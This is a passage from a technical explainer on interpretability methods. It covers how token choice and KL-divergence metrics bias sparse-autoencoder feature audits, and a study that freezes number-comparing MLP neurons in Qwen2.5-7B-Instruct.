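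Pairs of the SAEs chose the same token for a feature only 13.9% of the time. Picking at random among the tokens where the feature was active would have given 3.5%, but most comparisons still used different tokens. Agreement was 18.1% with a quarter as much text, so more data made the problem worse because there were more tokens to choose from.

Noël then separated the variation in measured effects into several parts, including disagreement between the SAEs about individual features. That disagreement fell from 7.6% of the variance to zero when all six SAEs were measured at the same tokens, and from 11.9% to 2.4% in a second model, Gemma 3 1B. The comparison covers only features that were active at common tokens in all six SAEs (93 in the first model and 53 in the second), so it describes fairly well-matched features.

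The model determines an MLP neuron's activation, so two researchers using the same texts would choose the same token as its most active. They might choose different tokens if their texts differed, and the neuron's effect at its most active token may differ from its effect elsewhere. The verb-agreement studies avoid this problem because their prompts fix the positions and they score a neuron separately at each one.

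An audit also has to choose how to measure an ablation's effect. Noël uses the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after the ablation. This is zero when nothing changes and can't be negative, so its derivative at the unmodified activation is zero for every neuron. A gradient ranking therefore has to use another metric, such as a logit difference, and an ablation test based on KL divergence compares the ranking with a different quantity. The ranking of a confidence neuron, for example, could look like an error even if it is correct for its own metric.

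For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If a feature is twice as active at one token as at another and the model responds in the same way at both, ablating it has four times the effect at the first. Dividing the effect by the size of the change still leaves a factor of two. Measuring at the most active token therefore favours features with occasional high peaks. Noël reports that either dividing by the size of the change or leaving out special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, can reverse which of two groups of features appears to have the larger effect on the same data.

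### Freezing the neurons that compare two numbers

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) chose the position, readout and baseline to fit a specific claim about how a model works. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers, using 1,000 random pairs in both orders. The model stores each number along its own direction in the residual stream, and by layer 14 both are present at the second number's position. Patching the plane that contains the two directions can change which number the model gives. For example, when activations from the pair 60 and 10 are patched in, the model answers 3 when given 3 and 10.

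To find which neurons read this plane, they ranked the MLP neurons in layer 14 by attribution score and plotted how the top ones respond to different pairs of numbers. Some of these neurons compare the two numbers only within a limited range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results, and some are positive for nearly every pair in which the second number is larger and negative for nearly every other pair.

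Hindupur and colleagues patched the plane again while holding 12 of these neurons, six in each layer, at their unpatched values. This made the patch much less effective at changing the answer. The test is more specific than zeroing the neurons because it measures how much of a known effect passes through them and leaves the rest of the network running as usual.

Decodability would have found the layer 15 neurons easily but could have missed those in layer 14 that are informative on only a small share of the pairs.

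As with verb agreement, a ranking like this needs testing on number pairs that weren't used to make it. Random sets of 12 neurons would be as easy to beat as the random SAE features were in the truth-probe study. A stricter control would freeze other neurons in the same two layers whose activations the patch changes by similar amounts.
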